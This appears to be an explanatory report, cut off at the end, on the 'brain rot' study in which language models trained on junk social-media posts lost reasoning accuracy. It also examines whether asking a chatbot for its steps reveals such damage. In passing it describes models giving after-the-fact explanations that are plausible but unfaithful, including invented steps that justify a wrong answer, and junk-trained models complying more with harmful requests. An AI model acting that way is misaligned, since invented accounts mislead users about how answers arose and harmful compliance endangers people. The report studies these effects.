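# Loss of step-by-step reasoning in language models trained on low-quality data, and whether asking for the steps reveals it

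## The advice to ask a chatbot for its steps, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Much of it comes from the internet, and a lot of it is rubbish. In October 2025, researchers at Texas A&M University, the University of Texas at Austin and Purdue University reported that extra training on social media junk made language models worse at answering reasoning questions, and that the wrong answers mostly came with no reasoning. They called the effect "brain rot", Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2024, which describes what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people.

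Advice for ordinary users followed within weeks. On 13 November 2025 the technology site ZDNET published "Does your chatbot have 'brain rot'? 4 ways to tell". According to *AI brain rot*, a summary of the article by the software vendor Eastgate Software, one warning sign is that the model cannot explain, step by step, how it produced an answer it has already given. The other signs are boastful or manipulative phrasing, forgetting what came earlier in the conversation, and claims that nobody can verify. To check for the first sign, a user is supposed to ask the chatbot how it got its answer and treat a poor reply as a symptom.

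### The study behind the advice

In *Does your chatbot have 'brain rot'?*, the news digest Briefly reproduces two passages of the article. One identifies the source as a paper that a team from the three universities had published the month before. That paper is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, by Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025). It was then a preprint, posted before peer review, and Fortune labelled it as one in the headline of *Just like humans, AI can get 'brain rot' from low-quality text* (2025). The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has since accepted the paper, according to Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026).

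None of the experiments in the study's main text tested the advice. Xing and colleagues measured reasoning with multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, and where they wanted the models to reason, they added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. They made this request before the model answered, and did not ask a model afterwards how it had reached its answer. The closest experiment was an attempted repair, in which a damaged model criticised its own draft answer and was then asked to write a better one. This tested whether the model could correct an answer, which it could do well or badly without describing how it had produced the draft.

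Eastgate Software attributes the warning signs to the study, but the paper's main text contains no checklist for users. Xing and colleagues call for routine "cognitive health checks" on deployed models and suggest screening training data by how much engagement a post attracted, both of which are tasks for whoever trains and runs the model.

The paper also gives some reason to be wary of the advice. To measure changes in personality, the researchers used a test that puts the model in a concrete situation and records which option it picks. They avoided questionnaires in which a model describes itself, because models "can make up answers". A model's account of its own steps is also a self-report, so the same worry may apply, though the researchers did not extend it to reasoning.

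### Two claims, and a third that readers may add

The advice combines two claims. The damage claim is that training on low-quality data destroys a model's multistep reasoning. The detection claim is that a model's failure to lay out the steps behind an earlier answer reveals such damage. The detection claim does not follow from the damage claim, because even if every damaged model skipped steps, many undamaged models might skip them too.

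The study and the popular test also concern text written at different times. In the study, models left out reasoning that should have come before the answer. Texas A&M Stories describes this thought-skipping as leaving out steps, or not "thinking" at all, and Xing and colleagues count three forms of it: no reasoning, no plan, and planned steps left out. The popular test concerns text that the model writes after answering, on request. A model could plausibly be bad at reasoning before it answers and still be fine at writing out steps afterward.

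"Destroys" is also a strong word, because the junk-trained model that Xing and colleagues examined most closely still got over half of the harder science questions right when they asked it to reason first. A model might lose some accuracy, stop writing steps while still being able to write them, or lose the ability altogether. A user who asks for the steps would probably see different things in each case.

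People can also easily read a weaker claim into the advice, though the advice does not need it. This good-steps claim is that good steps mean a good answer. It has nothing to do with training data or damage, and it concerns a single answer, whereas the detection claim concerns a whole model. Someone who asks a chatbot for its steps and receives tidy ones will naturally worry less about the answer, but whether they should is a separate question with its own evidence.

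### How a model comes to write steps at all

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may each be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this loop hundreds of times to produce a long reply. Because the model's input includes everything it has already written, a written step can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer.

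A model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for individual users, explains that the model learns to predict the next word by learning statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, mostly public text from the internet or private collections. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This adjustment works the same way for a proof and for a post about a miracle diet, so the choice of text matters a good deal.

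In continual pretraining, a developer takes an already trained model and continues next-word training on new raw text. This is a way to keep a model up to date with the web, but Xing and colleagues point out that the volume of new text makes careful selection hard. Their experiment used posts from Twitter, now X, as the new text. Junk data here means low-quality training text, which the study defines in two ways. M1 covers short and popular posts, and M2 covers sensational or superficial ones.

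A model trained only on raw text tends to continue a question, perhaps with more questions, when a user wants an answer. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on example requests paired with replies. After training their models on the posts, Xing and colleagues instruction-tuned them again on 5,000 examples so that they would respond as assistants. This makes the results a little harder to interpret, because a habit of writing out steps could come from raw text or from example replies, and later training of either kind could weaken it.

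The study therefore needs to compare the damaged model with two others. The base model is the model before it was trained on any posts, and the control model went through the same training as the damaged one but on the comparison data. If the damaged model does worse than the base model, the further training harmed it, but only a gap between the damaged model and the control model can be attributed to the junk data. A chatbot user can't make either comparison, because they have only the current model and perhaps a memory that it used to be better.

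A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain of Thought Reasoning*, from the online school DeepLearning.AI, recommends prompting for one when a model reaches a wrong conclusion too quickly. The user rewords the request so that the model has to produce a series of relevant steps before answering. Newer reasoning models don't need this rewording, because developers train them to write a long trace first, in which the model may try an approach, check it, drop it and start another. Some products hide the trace or show only a summary. A user who then asks for the steps gets newly written text and may have no way to compare it with the original trace.

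### The same steps, before and after the answer

If a user asks a chatbot to work through 17 × 24 before giving the result, the model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that together they make 408. When it produces the 408, the 340 and the 68 are already part of its input, so it can use them.

Now the user starts a fresh conversation and asks for only the number. The model writes 408 without writing out any steps. When the user asks how it got there, the model gives the same three lines, with 340, 68 and 408, perhaps in exactly the same words as in the first conversation. This time the lines played no part in producing the answer, because the answer came first. They are an after-the-fact explanation, meaning an account of its steps that a model gives when asked, once it has already answered. The network may have combined a 340 and a 68 internally, or it may have reproduced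 a product that appeared often in its training text, and the three lines would look the same in both cases.

The gap is easier to see when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model had given 418 as the answer to 17 × 24. When asked for its steps, it might multiply correctly, reach 408 and apologise, which would show the user that it can multiply when it writes out the work. Or it might write that 17 × 20 is 350, add 68 and repeat 418, which would show that it can make up steps that lead to an answer it has already given. The user would not learn from either response how the model first produced 418.

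Popular guidance often pairs asking a chatbot to think step by step with asking it afterwards for the steps it took. *Do you get ChatGPT to "think step by step"?*, a page by the software consultancy SSW, recommends adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. A few lines later, it recommends asking "Can you give me steps on how you got here?" to get an explanation of the AI's reasoning. SSW also notes that ChatGPT might correct itself when a user questions an answer. That is a decent reason to ask, but it is different from wanting to know how the model reached its original answer, let alone whether its training data was bad.

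An explanation is usually called faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and merely plausible if it only sounds as though it does. If a model recalls 408 from memory but presents long multiplication as its steps, the explanation is plausible but not faithful, even though every line and the answer are correct. A user therefore can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by checking the arithmetic.

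Writing the steps first does not guarantee faithfulness, either. A model can write 340 and 68 and then give an answer that it would have given without them. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, credits the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati with papers showing that chains of thought do not always correspond to what models do. The column is openly hostile to the technology, so it is weak evidence on its own, but experimenters can test the claim directly.

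### Misses and false alarms

If we treat asking a chatbot for its steps as a test, a miss means the test fails to flag a damaged model or a wrong answer, and a false alarm means it flags a sound model or a right answer.

It would be a miss if a junk-trained model answered without any reasoning but produced a fluent explanation on request. It would be a false alarm if an undamaged model named Canberra as the capital of Australia, was asked for its steps, and was judged damaged because its reply was thin or evasive. There may have been no steps worth reporting, so such a reply would not be evidence of damage. A sound model might also fail because the problem was too hard for it, or because the company running it had instructed it to be brief.

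How much a failed test means depends on how common damage is in the first place. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 chatbots out of 1,000 have suffered damage from junk data. Of those 50, 40 fail when asked for their steps. Of the 950 sound ones, 190 fail too. The test has caught four damaged chatbots in every five, which sounds respectable. But the share of failing chatbots that are actually damaged is

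40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. With these numbers a user who gets a bad explanation should still bet that the model is fine. To trust the test one would need both error rates and some idea of how often the damage occurs, and a story about a chatbot that could not explain itself supplies none of them.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The available evidence is of several kinds, and few of them speak to all three claims.

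| Kind of evidence | Damage claim | Detection claim | Good-steps claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiments | The most direct test, since researchers choose the data and can compare with a control model | Little, unless someone also asks the damaged model for its steps afterwards | Little |
| Transcripts and repair attempts | Whether a model has lost the ability to reason or only the habit of writing steps | Whether a request brings the steps back, which would let a damaged model pass | Whether accuracy returns along with the steps |
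| Experiments on explanations | Nothing about training data | Whether an after-the-fact explanation describes the earlier computation | Whether sound-looking steps and the real cause of an answer can come apart |
| Statistics on steps and correctness | Nothing about causes | Little, because a sound model also gives wrong answers | The most direct test, with rates of misses and false alarms |
| Records of deployed systems | Whether products get worse, and from what causes | How people actually noticed the decline | Little |
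| Studies of human readers | Nothing | Whether a user could recognise a bad explanation | Whether tidy steps lead people to accept wrong answers |

To test the detection claim, experimenters could give the same problems to a junk-trained model, its base model and its control model, and ask after each answer how the model reached it. Raters who don't know which model is which would then mark the failures, and the experimenters would count the misses and false alarms. The choice of problems would matter, because a sound model has no steps to lay out when a question needs only recall. It would also matter whether the raters were specialists or ZDNET readers. A good result on one small model might not carry over to a reasoning model with a hidden trace.

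## The experiment that trained models on junk social media posts

To test the damage claim, Xing and colleagues trained copies of four models on different sets of posts and gave every copy the same tests. They have revised their paper since October 2025. Most press coverage describes the first version, whose main numbers also appear in the anonymous copy submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The revised version, subtitled *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X*, replaces one comparison group, adds several others and makes slightly weaker claims. In the first abstract, they wrote that data quality "is a causal driver" of declining ability, but in the revised one they wrote that the social effects of data "could be" one.

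### The posts

The researchers started from one million public Twitter posts, with counts of their likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They removed any post with characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. The first version of the paper and Texas A&M Stories both date the posts to 2010, but the revised version gives 2021 to 2023. The later dates are more plausible because the experiment needed thousands of posts of at least 100 tokens, and hardly any English post could have been that long under Twitter's 140-character limit in 2010.

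Under M1, a post is junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 total interactions. Thirty tokens is the median length in the pool, and only about 3% of posts get more than 500 interactions. The M1 control posts have more than 100 tokens, a length that only about 1% of posts exceed. In the first version they could have up to 500 interactions, but in the revised version they must have none. The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* mistakenly gives the length limits in words, but the error is small because 30 tokens of English are usually somewhat fewer than 30 words.

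The control posts ran out at 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut the junk set to about the same number of tokens. Dividing that total by the post lengths gives more than 40,000 posts in the junk set and at most about 12,200 in the control set. A model in the junk group was therefore also trained on far more beginnings and endings of posts, and on no text longer than a few short sentences.

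For M2, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label posts as junk or high-quality. Under its instructions, junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam, boastful lifestyle posts and "extremely brief content" without context. High-quality posts were supposed to be accurate, thoughtful or educational. Three graduate students labelled a random sample using the same criteria, and their labels matched the model's 76% of the time.

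That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two labellers who assigned the labels at random, in the same proportions, would still agree on about 53% of posts. The counts in Xing and colleagues' ICLR submission add up to 107 agreements on 141 posts. The students thought about three in ten of the posts that GPT-4o-mini called junk were fine. The M2 junk and control sets therefore each contain some of both kinds of post, which would tend to make any real effect look smaller.

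### The training and the tests

The four models were Meta's Llama3 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All four could already answer as assistants. The researchers continued next-word training on mixtures with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% junk, making three passes (epochs) through the text and letting every parameter change. The 5,000 instruction-tuning examples came from Alpaca, a public collection from Stanford, and the researchers also trained the base model on them to make the comparison fair.

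The school science questions came from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, which has an easier and a harder set. The study used 1,172 questions from the harder set, ARC-Challenge. The paper's table of benchmarks mistakenly describes ARC as visual puzzles on grids, which are a different test, ARC-AGI. The mistake also appears on Xing and colleagues' project page and remains in the revised paper. But the running text describes and cites the science questions correctly, so the scores are probably unaffected.

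A second test, RULER, measures how well a model finds and combines information in a long artificial text, here about 4,000 tokens. In safety and personality tests, training on M1 junk also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests and raised their scores for some unpleasant traits.

### How accuracy fell as the share of junk rose

The most complete results are for Llama3 8B. When prompted to think step by step, the base model answered 77.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. Copies of the model trained on the posts scored as follows.

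| Share of junk | M1, first version | M1, revised version | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control model) | 74.9 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 73.4 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 68.2 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 67.2 | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 57.2 | 67.7 |

Under M1, the score fell with each increase in the share of junk, in both versions. This is fairly good evidence that the junk itself had an effect, since an accident in a single training run would not produce such a consistent decline. The M2 scores show no such pattern. The model trained only on junk scored 8.9 points below its control, but mixing in 20% control data prevented the loss entirely.

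Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. If a model's true accuracy is p, then its score on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p around 0.72 and n = 1,172, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for one model's score and almost two for the difference between two models. The four M2 scores between 76.6 and 77.6 are therefore indistinguishable. The M1 gap between 0% and 100% junk is 14.9 points in the revised version, which is more than seven standard errors.

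The formula covers only the chance variation in which questions are on the test. Training also involves chance, because the order of the posts and other random choices affect the resulting model. Several runs per mixture would be better, but the paper gives one score for each. The appendix lists a second set of ARC and RULER scores for the same M1 mixtures, and none differs from the first version's main results by more than two points. This is some reassurance, but less than proper repeats would give, because it isn't clear whether the scores came from new training runs or just new tests of the old models.

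A more practical objection is that nobody would train a model on nothing but junk tweets. At 20% M1 junk, Llama's score was only 1.5 points below the control in the first version and 0.9 in the revised one, which could easily be chance. The best reply from Xing and colleagues is that their percentages describe the data used to update an existing model and aren't estimates of what the internet contains. A developer who updates a model with text from one platform could well use a high proportion of junk. Xing and colleagues also calculate that about 17% of the Pile, a large public training corpus, comes from social and user-written sources. Not all of that is junk, though, and a similar proportion of junk did no measurable harm to Llama's reasoning when the rest of the text was long, obscure tweets.

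### One average over four unequal models

To combine the models, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups as a fraction of the spread within them:

g = J × (mean score of control models − mean score of junk models) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the scores in the two groups. With few models, this ratio tends to come out too large, so J shrinks it. For two groups of four there are 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 degrees of freedom, and

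J = 1 − 3 / (4 × 6 − 1) ≈ 0.87

By the usual rule of thumb, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The paper reports g values above 0.3 for reasoning under both M1 and M2. These are the four models' M1 scores on ARC-Challenge, with the first version's figures for Llama.

| Model | Control, plain question | Junk, plain question | Control, step by step | Junk, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 47.8 | 41.6 | 74.9 | 57.2 |
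| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 45.6 | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 29.8 | 30.0 | 37.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.5 | 37.7 | 87.7 | 86.4 |

With step-by-step prompts, the average gap is about 7.5 points and s is about 24.9, so g is roughly 0.26, compared with 0.41 for plain questions. For M2, g is about 0.12 with step-by-step prompts and 0.21 without. Only one of these four values is above 0.3. The researchers may have computed the spread differently, but by the standard formula the effect on step-by-step reasoning is small.

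The small effect size probably doesn't mean much either, because s mostly reflects how much worse a model with half a billion parameters is at science than one with seven billion, which has nothing to do with junk. Comparing each model with its own control is more informative. With step-by-step prompts, all four lost accuracy, by 17.7, 4.9, 5.9 and 1.3 points. If junk made no difference and each model was as likely to rise as to fall, all four would still fall one time in sixteen. Llama accounts for more than half of the total loss, which is a problem because most of the paper's closer analysis uses Llama.

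### How much the models gained from reasoning first

To see whether junk damages step-by-step reasoning in particular, we can compare how much each model improves when it reasons before answering. In the first version, Llama's control model rose from 47.8 to 74.9, a gain of 27.1 points, while the junk model rose from 41.6 to 57.2, a gain of 15.6. Reasoning still helped the junk model, but only a little more than half as much as it helped the control.

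The first version describes the decline with chain of thought as "relatively smaller" but still large. In Llama's scores, however, the decline is larger with chain of thought. Under M1, the gap between control and junk was 6.2 points on plain questions (13% of the control model's score) and 17.7 points with chain of thought (24%). Under M2, the gaps were 4.8 points (10%) and 8.9 points (12%). The revised M1 scores show the same pattern, with gaps of 4.6 and 14.9 points.

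The phrase does fit two of the other models. Qwen2.5 7B lost 5.8 points without reasoning and 4.9 with it, while Qwen3 4B lost 3.8 and 1.3. Reasoning before answering added 37.0 points for the 7B control model and 37.9 for its junk-trained copy. For Qwen3, it added 46.2 and 48.7. Both models benefited from chain of thought at least as much after junk training as after control training, whereas we would expect the benefit to shrink if junk had destroyed their multistep reasoning. The smallest model resembles Llama, with a gain of 7.5 points after control training and 1.4 after junk training. Science questions for schoolchildren may be too easy for the two stronger models, and a harder test might reveal some loss.

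The paper also does not say whether it scored the plain and step-by-step ARC answers in the same way, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable. It used the lm-evaluation-harness, whose standard ARC task tries each option as a continuation of the question and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This can't work for chain of thought, where the model writes a reply and the software has to find the chosen letter in it.

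The scores suggest that the researchers did mix the two methods. Before any training on posts, Qwen3 4B scored 44.3 on plain questions and 89.9 with reasoning. Writing a few lines of reasoning first could plausibly help with school science, but doubling the score is a large gain. The model's plain scores on the easier questions are also erratic, at 68.1 for the base model, 52.3 for the M1 control model and 80.6 for the M2 control model. Plain scores like these may reflect how a model rates the wording of an option as much as what it knows.

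If so, the 27.1 points partly reflect the change of test and don't measure the value of reasoning alone. Comparing the junk and control models within either condition is still sound, because both took the same test. Comparing their gains is riskier, because it assumes that switching tests affects both models equally. A junk-trained model that reached the right answer but failed to state the letter in the expected form would lose marks only on the written test. Llama's 17.7-point gap may therefore partly reflect answers in the wrong format as well as a loss of reasoning.

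### Whether short posts, popular posts or just more training did the damage

M1 combines two properties, popularity and length, so its result could mean that short texts make models write short answers. Length is also related to quality. In the ICLR submission, Xing and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 between a post's length and its quality label, compared with 0.07 between its popularity and that label. Popularity and length were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

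To separate the effects of length and popularity, the researchers trained Llama on posts selected by one property at a time. Selecting by length alone, with short posts as junk and long ones as control, produced a 10-point gap on ARC-Challenge with reasoning. Selecting by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points, close to the 17.6 for the full M1 definition in the same comparison. On RULER, length produced the larger gap, 16.9 points against 13.7 for popularity, which makes sense because RULER tests long texts and the junk posts were short. The popularity result is the best answer to the objection about length, since it shows a large loss of reasoning accuracy even when posts weren't selected by length.

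Like counts are metadata and presumably never entered the training text, so the harm must come from something in the popular posts themselves. In random samples of 5,000 posts per set, the junk posts scored higher than the control posts for toxicity, insults and anger, and used "I" and "me" more often. The researchers treat these differences as possible links and do not claim to have shown that any of them caused the damage. They also checked for repeated posts, which can harm training, and found that the M1 junk had fewer duplicates than its control. The model trained on popular posts of any length scored 54.1, slightly below the 57.3 for posts that were both popular and short, even though adding the length rule should presumably have made the damage worse. The three-point difference might be noise.

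The choice of control matters even more. Comparing short viral posts with long posts that nobody liked maximises the contrast, but a developer wouldn't normally use either. In the revised version, Xing and colleagues add two ordinary alternatives of the same size: a random selection of tweets, and text from C4, a large corpus of cleaned-up web pages. These are the results for Llama.

| Text for continued training | ARC-Challenge, plain | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER |
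|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.5 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| M1 control | 46.2 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 web pages | 45.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 42.3 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| M1 junk | 41.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

With reasoning, the junk model scored 20 points below the base model. But training on C4, which is roughly normal web text, also lowered the score by 10.6 points. More than half of the apparent damage might therefore come from the continued training itself, which can disturb a finished model whatever the text. The junk model scored 9.4 points below the C4 model, about half the 17.7-point gap that the first version reported against its own control. The 9.4-point gap is still much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, and Xing and colleagues are right that the model trained on junk did worse than those trained on either of the ordinary texts.

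On plain questions, the junk model scored only 0.7 points below the model trained on random tweets, so choosing short, viral tweets did almost no detectable extra harm. Random tweets also account for most of the loss on RULER. For these two tests, the main problem seems to be training on tweets at all, and only the step-by-step score drops much further when the tweets are short and popular. It is unclear why long, ignored tweets should preserve reasoning better than cleaned web pages do, and the paper doesn't explain this in detail. This result suggests that "low quality" is too simple a description of how these texts differ.

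### Training settings, Alpaca and larger models

The damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At the rate used for the main results, the M1 control and junk models scored 46.2 and 41.6 on plain ARC-Challenge questions. At a rate ten times higher, they scored 37.0 and 25.2, and the junk model's score was about what guessing among four options would give. At a rate ten times lower, they scored 50.4 and 46.3. The junk model still trailed the control by about four points, but it was within about a point of the base model's 47.5, so a developer who used this rate would hardly notice a decline. The drawback of the lower rate is that the model also learns less from the new text.

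Repetition made less difference. The gap on the same questions was 3.3 points after one pass through the posts and 4.6 after three. This is evidence against the idea that the models deteriorated only because they were trained on the same tweets repeatedly.

The Alpaca examples may also have contributed, since many of the replies are short and could have taught the models to answer without reasoning. They can't alone explain why the junk model did worse than the others, because every model received the same examples and the base model still scored 77.2 with reasoning. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues also tested models before the Alpaca stage. On plain questions, the junk model was 5.2 points behind the control before that stage and 7.1 points behind after it. The junk may have weakened the model's tendency to write out steps, which Alpaca's short replies then eliminated. Testing this would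 require step-by-step scores from before the Alpaca stage, or a repeat of the experiment with example replies that contain full reasoning.

The same appendix lists the base model's ARC-Challenge score as 53.2, but the main results list it as 47.5. The higher figure is presumably for the model as Meta released it, without Alpaca training. If so, training on the 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered the base model's score on plain questions by almost six points, about as much as training on junk lowered the junk model's score.

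The four main models are all small, but the revised version adds a run with Llama3 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model. The larger model's score on plain ARC-Challenge questions also fell after training on M1 junk, from 57.8 to 52.7, compared with 47.5 to 41.6 for the 8B model. The researchers trained no control copy of the 70B model, so the drop could come from the junk or from the extra training. They also report no step-by-step score for it.

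The only evidence on reasoning models comes from Qwen3 4B. The paper's first version calls it an Instruct model, but the revised version identifies it as Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507, a reasoning model. It was the least affected of the four models, and its loss of 1.3 points with step-by-step prompts could be due to chance. Its training as a reasoning model may have protected it, or the questions may have been too easy to expose any damage. Training the Instruct and Thinking versions of the same model on the same posts, and testing both on harder problems, would help separate these explanations.

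## What the failed answers looked like, and whether the damage could be repaired

Xing and colleagues looked at the wrong answers Llama3 8B gave on ARC-Challenge when prompted to think step by step. They found five types of failure, the first three of which are forms of thought-skipping.

### Five types of failure

The paper illustrates the types with a question about an experiment on soap and bacteria, in a diagram that The Decoder reproduced. The labelling instructions in the appendix contain a shorter example, in which a model plans to name some candidates and then compare their weights, but names hydrogen and carbon and answers without comparing them. The table below uses this example for skipped steps, and examples invented for this report for the other types. All the examples assume that the question asks which element has the heavier atoms and that the model wrongly answers hydrogen.

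| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | Answers without any reasoning | Writes "hydrogen" and nothing else |
| No plan | Reasons without first breaking the problem into steps | Makes a few remarks about hydrogen, then answers |
| Skipped steps | Leaves out steps that it had planned | Plans to name the candidates and compare their weights, but only names them |
| Wrong logic | Follows a plan that does not fit the problem | Plans to pick the element that burns more easily |
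| Factual error | Makes a false claim along the way | Claims that hydrogen has more protons than carbon |

An answer can have more than one label, but some combinations are impossible because the researchers looked for factual errors and missing plans only in answers that contained some reasoning, and for skipped steps and wrong logic only in answers that contained a plan.

GPT-4o-mini, which had also labelled the posts for M2, sorted the failed answers. The description of the method doesn't mention any comparison between these labels and human judgement. The 76% agreement with graduate students was on the posts, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o-mini recognises a skipped step. The no-thinking label is probably the most reliable, because a bare answer is easier to spot than a flaw in an argument, which GPT-4o-mini has to follow first. For the no-plan label, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether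 the answer has an outline with explicitly numbered steps, so a good explanation in an ordinary paragraph could count as having no plan.

### Undamaged models skipped the reasoning too

The five types cover over 98% of the failures in every condition. The "no thinking" type appears in 84% of the failures of the model trained on M1 junk, but it also appears in over 70% of the failures in every other condition, including those of undamaged models. Combining these shares with the accuracy scores from the revised paper gives rough counts for the 1,172 questions.

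| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with no thinking | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 267 | At least 187 | At least 15.9% |
| M1 control | 327 | At least 229 | At least 19.5% |
| M1 junk | 502 | About 421 | About 36% |

The base model therefore gave wrong answers without reasoning to at least 187 questions, nearly one in six, even when prompted to think step by step.

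Training on junk data made the problem worse. The junk model gave about 175 more wrong answers than the control model. If at most 84% of the control model's wrong answers contained no reasoning, then more than 80% of the extra wrong answers contained none either.

For the detection claim, though, the shares of 84% and 70% matter more. A wrong answer from the junk model is at most 84 / 70 = 1.2 times as likely to lack reasoning as one from an undamaged model. If a user who had received a wrong answer thought there was a 5% chance that the model had junk damage, noticing the missing reasoning should raise that to 6% at most. The researchers also report these labels only for wrong answers, so we don't know how many right answers lacked reasoning and can't tell how much skipping it contributed to the errors.

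### A lost habit or a lost ability

These results could mean that the junk-trained model can still reason but has learned to answer briefly. If so, getting it to write the steps should bring back its accuracy. They could also mean that training damaged its reasoning, in which case the steps it writes wouldn't help.

Next-word training on short posts could plausibly teach a model to end its answers early. Training software usually adds a token to mark the end of each text, and the model learns to predict this token like any other. M1 junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens, so the end marker makes up at least one token in 30, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the control posts.

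A model can begin its reply to a science question by explaining or by stating the answer. Popular posts often make a claim without showing any working, so training on them may make the model somewhat more likely to state the answer first. Even a small increase could have a large effect, because a model that has already written "The answer is B" is likely to stop there.

Xing and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which short, fragmented and attention-seeking posts make models reply briefly and skip steps, but they did not test it. Length can't explain all the damage, because choosing posts by popularity alone harmed reasoning more than choosing them by length alone. A narrow vocabulary doesn't explain the damage, because the ratio of different tokens to total tokens was about the same in the junk and control sets. Researchers could test the brevity explanation by cutting the long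 control posts into pieces of fewer than 30 tokens and training a model on them. If this model also stopped reasoning, length would be the likely cause, since the content would be almost the same.

### Letting the model criticise its own answers

The researchers first tried to repair the model without any training. They reasoned that if the junk data had disrupted only the format of its answers, the model should recover once the missing parts were identified.

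A critic checked each draft answer for the five types of failure, and a short program turned the findings into instructions. If the draft had no thinking, the instruction was to justify the choice step by step. If it had a factual error, the instruction named the error and was to correct it. The junk-trained model then wrote a new answer using the question, the options, its draft and the critique. The critic was the junk-trained model itself in one version and GPT-4o-mini in the other.

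When the model critiqued its own answers, it skipped its reasoning less often but made more errors than it had without critique. This suggests it had lost more than the habit of writing out steps, because bringing the steps back didn't restore its accuracy. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage left the model unable to identify its own mistakes.

However, they compared the revised answers with the base model's ordinary answers and do not describe having the base model criticise and revise its own. Small models may be poor at self-criticism even when they are undamaged, and one that wrongly finds fault with a correct draft could replace it with a wrong answer. Without a base model or control model that also criticised itself, we can't tell how much of the increase in errors was due to junk data.

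In either case, the result counts against the popular test. A damaged model can apparently supply reasoning when told that its answer lacks it, so a user who asks for the steps would probably get them and wrongly conclude that the model is fine. Telling a model that its answer lacks reasoning is not identical to asking for the steps, but both prompt it to write steps that it had left out.

Critique from GPT-4o-mini worked much better. After six rounds, the junk-trained model skipped its reasoning about as often as the base model did and gave more correct answers. But GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model, and the researchers acknowledge that it supplied some reasoning about logic and facts. For example, a critique stating that carbon has more protons than hydrogen would nearly give the answer to the question about heavier atoms. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the damaged model still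 had the ability itself.

GPT-4o-mini also both wrote the critiques and later judged whether the failures were gone. A model that follows instructions to add numbered steps will do better on a check for numbered steps, whether or not its reasoning improves.

The first round of critique might be more informative than the sixth. Most of the wrong drafts contained no thinking, and the critique of those drafts contained a request for reasoning but no facts, so any recovery at that point would mostly come from the junk-trained model itself. Once later drafts contained reasoning, GPT-4o-mini could correct the content. The paper's text gives no accuracy figure for the first round.

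### Retraining on clean text and more examples

The researchers also tried to repair the damage with more training. They increased the number of Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts. Separately, they continued next-word training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 web pages, about twice the amount of junk, and then instruction-tuned the model again. The extra examples helped more than the web pages, but neither brought the model back to the base model's level.

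The table shows the gaps that remained after the best repair. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and a higher score on it means the model complied more.

| Test | Base model | Junk model | Gap before repair | Gap after best repair | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 77.2 | 57.2 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 14% |
| RULER | 93.9 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 9.0 | 61% |
| AdvBench | 61.4 | 88.8 | 27.4 | 17.4 | 36% |

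Retraining closed most of the gap on long texts but hardly any of the gap on step-by-step reasoning. Xing and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that RULER, the long-text test, mainly requires a model to follow simple instructions and find information, which instruction tuning teaches directly. They take the remaining gaps as evidence that the damage is deeply internalised.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Both treatments may harm reasoning even in an undamaged model, since the base model's scores had dropped after training on C4 and, apparently, after the first 5,000 Alpaca examples. Many of the Alpaca replies are short, so training on ten times as many seems ill-suited to teaching the model to write longer reasoning. The researchers chose general-purpose data so that the model wouldn't simply practise for the tests. This is sensible, but it means they tested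 whether more ordinary training repairs the model, not whether practice at reasoning does.

### Models that stop reasoning but can still do it

Other experiments separate the habit of reasoning step by step from the ability more clearly. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often a reasoning model wrote a complete trace before its answer, and how accurate its answers were when it did. If complete traces become rare but the answers that follow them stay accurate, the model has probably lost the habit but kept the ability.

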